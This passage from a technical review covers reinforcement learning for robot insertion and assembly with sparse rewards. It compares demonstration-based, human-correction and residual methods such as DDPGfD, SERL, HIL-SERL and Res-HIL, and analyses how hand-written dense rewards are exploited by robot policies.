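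Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, used this idea in a system called PARTS. They started with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. They then froze it and identified the subtasks where it often failed. For each of these, they trained a small residual policy to add a correction to the model's actions, using a binary reward for that subtask alone. These subtasks lasted 3 to 15 seconds and already had success rates above 25%, so even the hardest would have a 95% chance of a first success within 11 attempts.

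A Franka arm's success rate at unplugging a cable and inserting it into another router rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes of robot movement. For two tasks on a two-armed robot, Su and colleagues report an increase from 32% to 61%. These figures appear to average the share of bricks sorted in a Lego task, which rose from 54% to 82%, with the rate of complete success at putting earbuds into a case. If so, the earbud success rate rose from 10% to 40%, which matches the fourfold improvement they report.

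Three other methods were given the same amount of robot movement as PARTS. On the cable task, PARTS succeeded in 19 of 20 tests, against 14, 13 and 4 for the others. The method with 14 successes also concentrated its practice on the insertion, after a person chose when it should take over, so leaving out the easy part of the task can't alone explain the difference between 14 and 19. With 20 tests each, some of that difference could be luck.

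Each subtask reward needs its own success check, which must account for the next subtask. A robot that opens the earbud case but holds it at a bad angle has made the insertion harder, so Su and colleagues also required a suitable holding position. To save time, they often reset the robot only to the start of the earbud insertion, so successive attempts began with the case in nearly the same position. The policy could then overfit to that position and fail when the case was held differently. Periodically training new networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures reduced this problem, but someone still had to take the seated earbuds out of the case.

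### Cached partial assemblies

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) used easier starts much more extensively, in simulation. It trained one policy on the 20 tasks of a standard assembly board, including pegs, gears, connectors and nuts. The reward was 1 when the part came within 1 mm of its final position and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for large or forceful movements. Training used no demonstrations and no reward for progress, but many episodes began with the part already in the gripper or partly assembled.

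They adapted the method for creating these starts from *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026). That method places a part in its finished position and applies small random forces to dislodge it, which produces a range of partial insertions. A separate program finds about 1,000 ways to grip the part. The simulator discards physically impossible combinations and stores the rest for training.

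Zhang and colleagues chose each starting state with a weight close to √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the recent success rate from that state. The weight is highest for starts that succeed half the time, and a small added constant keeps every start in use. In their largest runs, this weighting reached a final success rate of 97.4%, compared with 84.3% when they chose all starts equally often.

The binary reward also did better than a dense version that added rewards for moving the gripper near the part and aligning the part with its target.

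| Training | Binary reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task | 81.4% | 78.3% |

With separate policies, the difference is only three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in the shared policy the dense terms favoured different partial solutions for different parts. Or the arm may have earned more by waiting. Each added term had a weight of 0.01, and an episode lasted up to 375 steps. If both terms can reach 1 per step before weighting, an arm that holds an aligned part without inserting it could collect up to 7.5 before discounting, while finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues took the weights from earlier work and don't report tuning them, so the result is weak evidence about dense rewards tuned for one task.

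The shared policy also learned three tasks with small parts that separate policies completed at most 0.3% of the time from random starts. But the run that reached 98.2% used about 64,000 simulated robots for 25,000 rounds of 32 steps, which would take one physical arm about 65 years at 25 steps per second. A version with about 1,000 simulated robots used the equivalent of a year of practice and reached 38.6%.

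Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested their policies on a physical robot. Yin and colleagues transferred policies to a real arm, but their reward included distance terms. A laboratory without a good simulator could copy only the general idea, by having the arm or a person set up partly finished assemblies.

### When the only successes are in the demonstrations

Demonstrations put successes into the replay buffer, but the policy may still never produce one itself. Shah's *Multimodal RLPD for Industrial Robotic Cable Insertion*, a report for a Stanford course, describes such a case. A conventional controller moved a simulated UR5e arm until the plug was within 4 cm of its port, and a learned policy then took over. Half of each training batch came from successful demonstrations and half from the policy's own attempts. In 88 attempts, the policy never inserted the plug, even partially.

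The critic's estimates first rose to about 82, close to the value of a seated plug in the demonstrations. As the buffer filled with failed attempts, the estimates fell to about 44, and the policy settled into holding the plug at the mouth of the port. Shah repeated the experiment with the exact port position in place of camera images and got the same result, which makes poor vision an unlikely cause. The mini-batch calculation above would have been misleading here because the batches included successes, but none from positions the policy had reached by itself.

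This is one student's project in simulation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of missing successes. The reward combined progress towards the port with a final score, so it wasn't sparse. Because of a force penalty, a failed push scored about 13, while hovering at the port scored about 25. The run was also short. A policy with a constant 1% success rate would go 88 attempts without a success 41% of the time.

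Shah proposed a scripted teacher that would take over whenever the plug drifted off the port's axis, so that the buffer would contain recoveries from the policy's own mistakes. An early version pushed the plug away from the port, and the project ended before the teacher worked.

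## Demonstrations, corrections and controllers as aids to a sparse reward

A distance term helps by raising the reward as the arm nears the socket. Demonstrations can make the critic's estimates rise in a similar way while the reward stays binary, because the value of a recorded success spreads back along the demonstrated path. The policy can follow these estimates towards the socket as long as the arm stays near that path. Away from the path, the critic's estimates are unreliable. An operator can correct the arm where it goes wrong, which adds recordings from those places. An existing controller can also help by moving the arm most of the way to the socket.

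### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Vecerik and colleagues designed their method, DDPG from Demonstrations (DDPGfD), for tasks where the finished state is easy to describe but a good distance function is hard to write. It builds on DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that trains a critic and then adjusts the policy in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Adding human data to an off-policy algorithm takes few changes:

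1. Before training, the algorithm loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer as ordinary transitions with rewards. It never deletes them.
2. The arm attempts the task with random noise added to its movements, and its transitions go into the same buffer.
3. For each update, the algorithm draws transitions according to a priority.
4. It trains the critic on a mix of one-step and n-step returns. With n = 5, for example, the value of a success can cross a 25-step demonstration in five updates instead of 25.
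5. It makes many such updates for every step of the robot.

The priority of transition i and its probability of selection are

p_i = δ_i² + λ·|∇ₐQ|² + ε + ε_D

P(i) = p_i^0.3 / Σ p_k^0.3.

Here δ is the critic's latest prediction error on the transition, and the second term measures how strongly the critic's estimate depends on the action. The constant ε gives every transition some chance of selection, and ε_D is a bonus for demonstrations only. The exponent reduces the differences between priorities, so a transition with 100 times the priority is only about four times as likely to be sampled. The algorithm also divides the weight of each update by P(i), which on average cancels the effect of sampling some transitions more often. The critic therefore trains on rare successes more regularly, with smaller updates, without giving them more weight overall.

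The number of updates per robot step is a compromise. Vecerik and colleagues could make up to 20 without learning less from each update, but chose 40 to learn more from each robot step. Repeated training on old data can give the critic wrong estimates for states it has never seen, and learning can then break down.

In DDPGfD, demonstrations affect the policy only through the critic. The policy isn't trained to copy the demonstrator, so it can leave the demonstrated path when the critic assigns a higher value to a faster one.

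### Demonstrations compared with a shaped reward

Vecerik and colleagues tested sparse and shaped rewards, each with and without demonstrations, which few later studies have done. The sparse reward was 10 when the plug came within a small tolerance of its final position, and the episode then ended. The shaped reward guided the plug to the opening and then into the socket, because a simpler reward based on distance had left the arm stuck against the outside of the socket.

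The DDPGfD experiments used four simulated insertion tasks: a rigid peg, a hard drive, a clip with two springy prongs and a plug on a flexible cable. For each task, a person recorded 100 demonstrations by moving a real arm by hand while the simulated arm followed. Each demonstration lasted about five seconds, and a full set took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. Plain DDPG used the same prioritised sampling, n-step returns and regularisation as DDPGfD, so the comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations.

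With the shaped reward, both DDPG and DDPGfD solved all four tasks. DDPGfD learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one, and it did better than plain DDPG with either. Its results also varied less over 64 trials. The trained policies needed only a quarter to half as many steps as the human demonstrations, while policies that only imitated the demonstrations did poorly on every task. Vecerik and colleagues scored all the policies by the shaped reward, which should have favoured the policies trained on it. DDPGfD's similar results with the two rewards are therefore good evidence that demonstrations can replace shaping on these tasks. However, the evidence consists of learning curves, without success rates.

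On the simulated clip, the researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100. One demonstration was enough for DDPGfD to learn the task, and the benefit of adding more had begun to level off by 50 to 100. This surprised them, since each demonstration contains only one rewarded transition.

The physical test was much smaller, with two runs on a nylon clip. DDPGfD with the sparse reward learned faster than plain DDPG with the shaped reward, but the two conditions differed in the reward and the demonstrations, so this test can't separate their effects. The sparse reward reduced the time spent tuning reward weights but not the sensing required, because the success check used the same position measurements as a distance reward.

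### Half of every batch

A later algorithm, RLPD, replaces the priorities with a simpler rule. It keeps the demonstrations and the robot's own experience in separate buffers and draws half of every batch from each, as *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 20 demonstrations of 50 steps each, recorded by a person, for a total of 1,000 transitions, of which 20 are successes. The robot's own buffer holds 100,000 steps, with 50 successes.

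| Source of the 256 transitions in a batch | Expected successes in the batch |
|---|---|
| The robot's own buffer | 0.13 |
| One buffer with the demonstrations mixed in | 0.18 |
| Half from the demonstrations, half from the robot | 2.6 |

Mixing the demonstrations into a large buffer barely helps, because they make up only 1% of it. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations raises the number of successes about twentyfold, no matter how many failures the robot adds to the buffer.

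The number of demonstrations doesn't affect this result. Half a batch is 128 transitions, and one in 50 is a success, so even a single demonstration would supply about 2.6 successes per batch, though they would all be copies of the same success. Extra demonstrations give the critic more varied successes. Slower demonstrations make successes less frequent. If the person takes 200 steps instead of 50, the demonstrations supply only 0.64 successes per batch.

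RLPD samples each of the 1,000 human transitions about once every eight updates, so a long run replays it thousands of times. It also makes several updates per robot step. It keeps the critic stable with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

The sampling rule can't supply experience that neither the person nor the robot has had, which may be why Shah's policy stalled at the port even though it was trained with the same rule.

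### SERL: 20 demonstrations and no corrections

SERL is a software package that combines RLPD with camera-based rewards, reset methods and a controller that limits contact forces. The controller matters for a sparse reward because the arm has to explore by touching things. While the arm is in contact, SERL limits how far the controller's target can move ahead of it, which caps the force without slowing the arm in free space.

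Luo, Hu and colleagues trained a Franka arm on three tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each.

| Task | Success check | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a connector into a circuit board | Position of the gripper | 20 minutes |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | Camera-based classifier | 31 minutes |
| Moving an object between two bins | Camera-based classifier | 105 minutes for two policies |

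The bin task needed a second policy to carry the object back, which replaced manual resets. All the reinforcement learning policies succeeded in 100 of 100 tests. Compared with policies that only imitated 100 expert demonstrations, they succeeded ten times as often on the circuit board, five times as often on the cable and 1.7 times as often on the bin task, and they were at least twice as fast. Researchers at another university then set up a peg insertion with SERL in under three hours, and their policy succeeded in 100 of 100 tests after 19 minutes of training.

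The classifier reward in SERL may not be binary. The paper defines it as the logarithm of the estimated probability of success, which is close to 0 for a clear success and negative otherwise. A frame rated at 1% would get a reward of −4.6 and one rated at 0.1% would get −6.9, so two failed attempts could receive different rewards. If the code uses the formula as written, the classifier's uncertainty could guide the arm a little, or mislead it.

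SERL includes an optional defence against policies that fool the classifier. It adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data as a failure and retrains the classifier as the policy learns.

Luo and colleagues didn't train SERL with a dense reward. They compared its results with published figures for older systems, some of which used shaping, but warned that differences in equipment and set-up make direct comparison difficult. The results show that a sparse reward with 20 demonstrations can be enough on these tasks, but they don't show whether a distance term would have made learning faster or slower.

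### Corrections while the arm practises

HIL-SERL, from the same group, adds an operator who watches the arm and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to fail. The operator steers with a SpaceMouse, a six-axis joystick, and then hands control back. The system stores these corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the robot's buffer, but it stores the policy's own transitions only in the robot's buffer. The half of each batch that comes from people is therefore drawn from corrections as well as demonstrations, and the corrections show how to get out of positions that the original demonstrations never reached.

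For each task, Luo and colleagues first collected about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure for the classifier. A person can produce these in roughly ten attempts at the task. For most tasks they then recorded 20 demonstrations. At first the operator intervened often and for long stretches. As the policy improved, the corrections became shorter and rarer, and by the end of training the policy worked without them.

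Each policy had 100 test trials. On all but the last two tasks, the imitation policies in the table had the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. On the last two tasks, they had 200 and 50 demonstrations instead.

| Task | Training time | Imitation: success, time | HIL-SERL: success, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79%, 6.7 s | 100%, 3.3 s |
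| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26%, 13.4 s | 100%, 6.7 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41%, 20.3 s | 100%, 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2%, 9.1 s | 100%, 7.2 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79%, 16.1 s | 100%, 13.6 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46%, 3.9 s | 100%, 3.8 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

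The imitation policies learned from similar human data, so the improvement came from learning with the reward. On three tasks, Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tried other ways to use demonstrations.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
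| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Residual learning on an imitation policy | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With no human help, the arm learned nothing useful from the binary reward. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping, which is mostly one fast, rehearsed motion. For the memory card and the dashboard panel, where the arm must react to contact and retry, corrections made a large difference even compared with ten times as many demonstrations. This supports Shah's diagnosis that a policy needs examples of recovery from its own mistakes.

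Luo and colleagues avoided shaping because it takes time to design for each task and may be impossible for some complex ones. They didn't test a dense reward, either alone or with demonstrations, so the 0% results without help show how much a binary reward depends on that help on these tasks, but not how a well-tuned dense reward would have done. Their argument against shaping is still easy to believe for a task like fitting the timing belt, because the belt bends unpredictably and an engineer would have to define and measure how far it is from being fitted.

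### Learning an addition to an existing controller

Residual reinforcement learning starts from a controller or policy that already does part of the task. The robot carries out

a = a_base + a_res,

where a_base comes from the existing controller and a_res from a new policy that learns by trial and error. According to Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, Johannink and colleagues demonstrated this on real assembly tasks with a conventional feedback controller as the base. Later projects used policies trained on demonstrations instead.

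The base controller makes early successes more likely. If it brings a plug to within 1 mm of the socket, the new policy only has to search the last millimetre rather than find a path from 50 mm away. When Schoettler and colleagues gave their base controller a target that was wrong by 1 mm, it still inserted the plug 60% of the time. At that rate, the first success takes fewer than two attempts on average, so the binary reward is no longer sparse in practice.

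A residual policy keeps this advantage only if it changes the base policy's behavior very little at first. Iavorskaia and colleagues set the last layer of the new network to zero, so the robot starts out behaving exactly like the base policy. Otherwise, random additions from the untrained network can spoil movements that already worked.

Another safeguard is to limit the size of the residual policy's addition. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. This protects good behaviour but also limits what the residual policy can fix. If the base policy moves the arm 5 mm in the wrong direction and the largest allowed addition is 2 mm, the arm still moves 3 mm the wrong way.

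Residual learning depends heavily on the base policy. In the HIL-SERL experiments, it reached 97% success on flipping but 0% on the memory card and dashboard panel tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to the base policies, which were trained by imitation and did badly at precise work. On those two tasks, residual training also eliminated the little success the base policies had.

### Tasks where HIL-SERL failed in 2026

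Three groups that tested HIL-SERL against their own new methods reported in 2026 that it learned slowly or not at all on their tasks.

Iavorskaia and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested their method, Res-HIL, on five tasks with a UR5 arm. Res-HIL first trains a base policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then freezes it and learns a residual policy with help from an operator. HIL-SERL used the same 20 demonstrations, and both methods trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg and 45 minutes on everything else.

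| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

They repeated the training three times and tested each policy on 50 starting positions, so the difference on the cable task is probably not due to luck. The robot had to route the cable around a post and then plug in its end, and an attempt counted as a success only if it did both. A policy that starts from scratch has to learn the whole sequence in 45 minutes, whereas the base policy could already do it about half the time with two cameras and more often with three.

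HIL-SERL was faster on the insertions, with successful attempts taking 2.0 to 2.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 to 6.0 for Res-HIL. Part of its speed on the vent came from pushing the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts, instead of inserting one edge first. Counting those attempts as successes would raise its score from 84% to 100%. Res-HIL stayed closer to the human method, so it kept the correct order but was slower.

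Res-HIL adds small penalties to a sparse reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. It penalises the three movements before an operator steps in by 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order. The penalties apply only to the first two interventions in an episode, so they total at most about 0.2, but they give feedback before the attempt ends. Without them, the easy peg policy had reached only 92% after 30 minutes, while the full method reached 100% in eight minutes.

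Imitating the corrections directly made a bigger difference. If the base policy commands a 3 mm move to the left and the operator instead moves the robot 1 mm to the right, the residual policy learns to add 4 mm to the right. Without this imitation, success on the easy peg was 20% after 30 minutes, below the 36% of the base policy alone.

Residual learning without an operator also made a good policy worse. A base policy trained on 100 demonstrations inserted the easy peg 84% of the time, but only 4% after training with ResFiT, an earlier residual method. The drop may be due more to the short training time or the settings than to residual learning in general. Su and colleagues improved their frozen model without corrections, although the robot practised only short subtasks that the model could already do fairly often.

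*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2026) reported even lower scores for HIL-SERL. The team used a UR5e arm and gave every method the same 20 demonstrations.

| Task | HIL-SERL | Imitation with corrections | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95.0% |
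| Picking up and inserting a plug | 0% | 5.0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL uses a sparse reward, with a positive value for success and a constant penalty for every other step. "Shaping" in the paper's title refers to the critic. The method trains a separate reference policy and critic, mainly on successful human experience, and raises the main critic's estimates when they fall below the reference. It also lowers the value of movements that led to a correction. The operator can mark a state as hopeless, so that the critic predicts no success from there.

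The reference helps the value of a success reach the start of a long task sooner. On a cable-routing attempt of 57 steps, Luo, Wang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the return the robot actually received. After about five minutes of training, the average error was 0.14 with the reference and 0.65 without it. Without the reference, the critic was reasonably accurate near the end of the task but greatly undervalued the earlier movements. Removing the reference cut the final success rate on this task from 95% to 46.7%.

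ReF-HIL also restricts the policy to movements similar to those a person might make. The policy can follow the critic freely among these movements, but the estimated value of any other movement falls with its distance from the reference movement. The restriction raised success on the cable task by 18 percentage points. On the gear task, success was slightly higher without it, at 100%, possibly because the operator's corrections were inconsistent.

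The third group, Liu and colleagues at Huawei, tested HiL-ResRL on picking and placing a plug, standing it upright and inserting it into a socket with several holes. The operator assigned a binary reward by hand, because the camera couldn't always show whether the plug was fully inserted. Training was limited to 1.5 hours per task. HiL-ResRL raised the success rates of two kinds of base policy from 50–80% to over 90%. HIL-SERL converged poorly and levelled off at a lower success rate on the upright placement and the insertion, which both need precise control of orientation.

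### How much weight the failures deserve

These results show that 20 demonstrations and some corrections are not always enough for a binary reward. They are weaker evidence about the limits of HIL-SERL, because it might have learned some of the tasks on which it scored zero with more time or better settings. In the original HIL-SERL experiments, training took 2.5 hours for picking up and inserting a USB plug and six hours for the timing belt. ReF-HIL needed about 41 minutes to reach 90% on its similar plug task, and the six hours for the timing belt were eight times the longest budget in the Res-HIL experiments.

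The baseline results also vary a lot between laboratories. HIL-SERL reached at least 94% on both peg insertions in the Res-HIL experiments, but only 6.7% on the gear in the ReF-HIL experiments. The gear may be harder, but the results also depend on the operator's corrections, and a group that has spent months on its own system may correct the arm in ways that suit that system better. Luo and colleagues calculated variation from three batches of 20 tests of the final policies, which doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ.

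The three groups gave the robot a better starting policy, used the corrections more directly or made the critic learn more from human successes. None of them added a distance-to-goal term to the reward. Only Res-HIL changed the reward from step to step, and its penalties came from the operator's decisions. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how a hand-written dense reward would have performed on the same tasks.

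### Operator time and the quality of corrections

The main drawback of this approach is that an operator has to watch the arm throughout training. For the timing belt, the operator also reset the task by hand for six hours. The robot was moving for about half of that time, since the run's 108,000 steps at ten per second take three hours.

The Res-HIL experiments allow a rough comparison between training and using the same time to record more demonstrations. The table assumes that recording 20 demonstrations takes a fifth as long as recording 100, and that the operator stays for all 45 minutes of training.

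| Task | 100 demonstrations, imitation only | 20 demonstrations, then Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|
| Peg, hard | 30 minutes, 60% | 51 minutes, 96% |
| Vent lid | 45 minutes, 80% | 54 minutes, 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 60 minutes, 80% | 57 minutes, 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 60 minutes, 92% | 57 minutes, 100% |

On the cable, the two approaches take about the same time, and reinforcement learning raises the success rate by eight percentage points. Whether that is worth the extra equipment and software depends on how serious a failure would be. On the hard peg, the gain is much larger, but the operator spends 21 more minutes. The table leaves out the learning system's setup time, which would matter a lot for a single task but less for a series of tasks.

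An operator can also reduce wear and interruptions. In an hour of training on the socket with several holes, Liu and colleagues counted 15 emergency stops without human help and two with it. Some of the time spent on corrections would therefore otherwise have gone to restarting the robot.

Luo and colleagues found that HIL-SERL learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the critic overestimate values, especially early in training. This probably happens because the critic assigns a high value to the bad position the operator rescued the arm from, even though the policy can't yet succeed from there.

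The more closely a method copies the operator, the more poor corrections can harm it. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on the cable branches by adding a constant penalty for departing from the reference movement. After about 70 minutes, the policy with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and still needed help, while the one without it reached 90% on its own. They trained each version only once. In Res-HIL, however, imitating the corrections was essential on the easy peg. The two methods use imitation differently, and the ReF-HIL policy in the cable test already had other guidance from human data, so engineers who copy either system should be wary of changing only the imitation term.

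## Hand-written dense rewards and how policies exploit them

An engineer can also guide the arm without demonstrations or an operator, by hand-writing a dense reward. These rewards usually add up a few standard terms, each of which requires a measurement at every step.

| Term | Example | Measurement on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | minus the distance from the plug to its seat | positions of the plug and the socket |
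| Alignment | distances for two or more points on the plug, so that tilt counts | orientation of the plug in the gripper |
| Contact force | −0.1 per newton | force at the wrist, or joint torques |
| Stage bonus | 0.25 while a brick is at least 3 cm above the table | position of the brick |
| Action cost | minus the squared acceleration of the joints | joint angles over time |

Action costs need the least equipment, because an arm already measures its own joints. Reward terms that depend on objects usually need extra sensors. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) describes a pancake-flipping robot whose reward depended on the pancake's path through the air, which the researchers tracked with markers and motion-capture cameras.

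A binary reward can need the same equipment. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (2020) used motion capture on a real Sawyer arm just to determine whether a ball had landed in a cup. But a binary reward needs accurate measurements only near the goal, while a distance term needs them along the whole path.

The policy itself doesn't have to see these measurements. In a similar ball-catching task, *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) used the ball's position to compute the reward but withheld it from the policy, so the trained policy could run without the tracking equipment. The distance term in that task was

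r = 1 − tanh²(4.36·d),

where d is the distance in metres from the ball to the centre of the cup's opening. The reward is 0.05 at half a metre, 0.83 at 10 cm and 0.998 at 1 cm. Keeping a term between 0 and 1 makes it easier to combine with others, but this one is almost flat near the target. That is fine for a cup with a radius of 11 cm. For a plug that tolerates less than a millimetre of error, the last centimetre would add only 0.002 to the reward.

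### A two-phase reward for insertion

Vecerik and colleagues wrote a shaped reward that separates reaching the socket from pushing the plug in. For a single point at the tip of the plug, it works like this:

D = distance from the opening to the seated position

c_g = distance from the tip to the seated position, or D if that is smaller

c_o = distance from the tip to the opening if c_g = D, otherwise 0

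r = −α·log(β·(c_o + c_g)), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

While the plug is outside, c_g stays at D and only c_o changes, so the reward guides the tip to the opening. Once the tip is inside, c_o is zero and c_g guides it down. Adding D during the first phase keeps the reward from dropping when the tip enters, so the reward rises throughout a normal insertion.

The table applies the formula to the USB plug from the first section, assuming an opening 9.5 mm above the seated position. The values of α and β are illustrative, chosen to give a reward of 0 at 50 mm and 1 at 0.5 mm.

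| Position of the plug | Distance to seat | c_g | c_o | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, above the socket | 50 mm | 9.5 | 40.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Jammed against the casing, 3 mm to one side | 10 mm | 9.5 | 3 | 12.5 | 0.30 |
| Centred, 2.5 mm above the opening | 12 mm | 9.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Centred, about halfway in | 5 mm | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Fully seated | 0 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

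The plain distance ranks the jammed plug above the centred one. The two-phase reward reverses that order, though only just.

Because of the logarithm, each halving of the remaining distance adds the same amount to the reward, here 0.15. Moving from 2 mm to 1 mm therefore adds as much as moving from 50 mm to 25 mm, which keeps the reward informative at the end of the insertion. But if β were ten times smaller, the reward would reach its maximum 5 mm from the seat, and the arm would gain nothing by pushing the plug in the rest of the way.

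The full formula adds up these distances over several points on the part, such as the two prongs of the clip, so a tilted part scores lower than a straight one. It also weights each direction separately, and Vecerik and colleagues warn that these weights need very careful tuning. In the USB example, a sideways weight of 3 raises the sum for the jammed plug to 18.5, so it clearly scores lower than the centred one. With a weight of 0.5, the sum falls to 11 and the jammed plug again scores higher. With a weight of 10, if the socket has some play and the plug is 1 mm inside but 0.5 mm off centre, its weighted distance to the seat exceeds D. The formula then switches back to the reaching phase and gives a sum of 14.6, which is worse than staying centred above the opening.

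The published formula also contains errors. A bracket is missing, and c_o turns on only when c_g is greater than D, which can never happen because c_g is capped at D. The formula also subtracts 1 at the end, although the paper's text gives a range from 0 to 1. This subtraction can determine whether the arm earns more reward by finishing or by waiting. The version above follows the text.

### A plug stuck outside the socket

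Vecerik and colleagues wrote the two-phase reward because a simpler one had failed. In their initial experiments, DDPG with a plain distance reward quickly brought the plug to rest against the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening. They don't specify whether these experiments used a simulated or a physical arm.

This is a local optimum, a position from which every small change makes the reward worse. If friction holds the jammed USB plug in place, the arm has to lift it before moving it sideways. Lifting it by 2.5 mm increases the distance to the seat from 10 mm to 12.4 mm, and centring it then reduces the distance only to 12 mm. The arm gets a better reward than it had in the jammed position only once the plug is going in. The two-phase reward also drops when the arm lifts the plug, but it recovers as soon as the plug is centred.

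The best policy under the plain distance reward still inserts the plug, since only a seated plug has a distance of zero, but the arm hasn't found that policy. More exploration, a few demonstrations or easier starting positions can therefore solve the problem without changing the reward. They won't help if the wrong behaviour earns a higher reward than the right one, because better exploration then only finds the wrong behaviour sooner.

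### A flipped brick and a ball against the cup

A shaping term usually measures something that goes along with success, and a policy can sometimes produce the measurement without the success. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found an example while training a simulated Jaco arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. These were the parts of their reward:

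| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Fingers approaching the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Held brick approaching the second one | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |

The height condition was meant to detect a grasp, since the brick can't normally be that high unless the arm is holding it. But during development the reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick instead of grasping it, presumably because flipping raised that point far enough to count as a lift. The same project also produced a grasp that earned the grasping reward but made stacking impossible. Correcting the reference point would fix the flip but not the bad grasp, because that grasp really did lift the brick.

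Kober and Peters (2011), in *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, describe a similar failure in a task where a Barrett WAM arm swings a ball on a string into a cup. They first scored each attempt by the smallest distance between the ball and a single point on the cup. The algorithm improved this score, but the ball often hit the side of the cup. It is unclear from the description whether this happened on the physical arm or in simulation. They solved the problem by adding up the smallest distances to the top, centre and bottom of the cup.

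In a harder version of the game, where the cup is attached to the arm and the ball hangs below it, hitting the cup from underneath would score almost as well as a catch. Kober and Peters therefore measured the distance only at the moment when the ball passed the level of the rim on its way down:

r = exp(−100·d²),

with a reward of zero at all other times. With d in metres, a ball that passes through the centre earns 1, one that misses the centre by 10 cm earns 0.37, and one that never rises above the rim earns nothing. This rules out hits from below, but it gives no guidance until the ball gets above the rim. To get that far, they started the arm from a human demonstration.

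### When waiting earns more than finishing

Suppose the arm is holding the plug just above the socket with 100 steps left, and a distance term pays 0.9 per step for being there. At γ = 0.99, hovering for all 100 steps earns

0.9 × (1 − 0.99^100) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 57.

If success earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the arm gives up 56 in reward by inserting the plug. The next table shows how the outcome depends on the sign of the term, the success bonus and whether success ends the episode.

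| Reward while hovering | Reward for success | Finish at once | Hover to the end | Finish on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 per step | 1, episode ends | 1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| 0.9 per step | 60, episode ends | 60 | 57.1 | 78.9 |
| 0.9 per step | 100, episode ends | 100 | 57.1 | 93.7 |
| −0.1 per step | 1, episode ends | 1 | −6.3 | −5.9 |
| 0.9 per step | 1 per step, episode continues | 63.4 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

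With a bonus of 60, the arm earns more by hovering for 99 steps and then inserting the plug than by inserting it at once, even though the bonus exceeds the 57 from hovering alone. Each step of delay earns 0.9 and reduces the value of the bonus by 1%, so finishing at once is best only if the bonus is above 90. In general, the bonus has to exceed the per-step hovering reward divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.97, the threshold falls to 30. Without discounting, no bonus is large enough, because waiting doesn't reduce it.

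The −0.1 in the fourth row is the same distance term with 1 subtracted at every step. Hovering now earns negative reward, so the arm should finish as soon as possible. The extra −1 in Vecerik and colleagues' formula therefore matters if success ends the episode, because a reward from −1 to 0 encourages finishing, while a reward from 0 to 1 may encourage waiting. Their policies did learn to insert the plug, so the version they ran evidently avoided this waiting problem. With negative rewards, however, the arm may again learn to trigger a safety stop to avoid further penalties.

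The last row keeps the positive term but continues the episode after success, as Vasan and colleagues did with their guiding reward. For the plug, finishing earns 63 and not pushing earns 57, a narrow margin if pushing carries any risk. If a failed push leaves the plug jammed in a position worth 0.3 per step, pushing is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 86% of the time.

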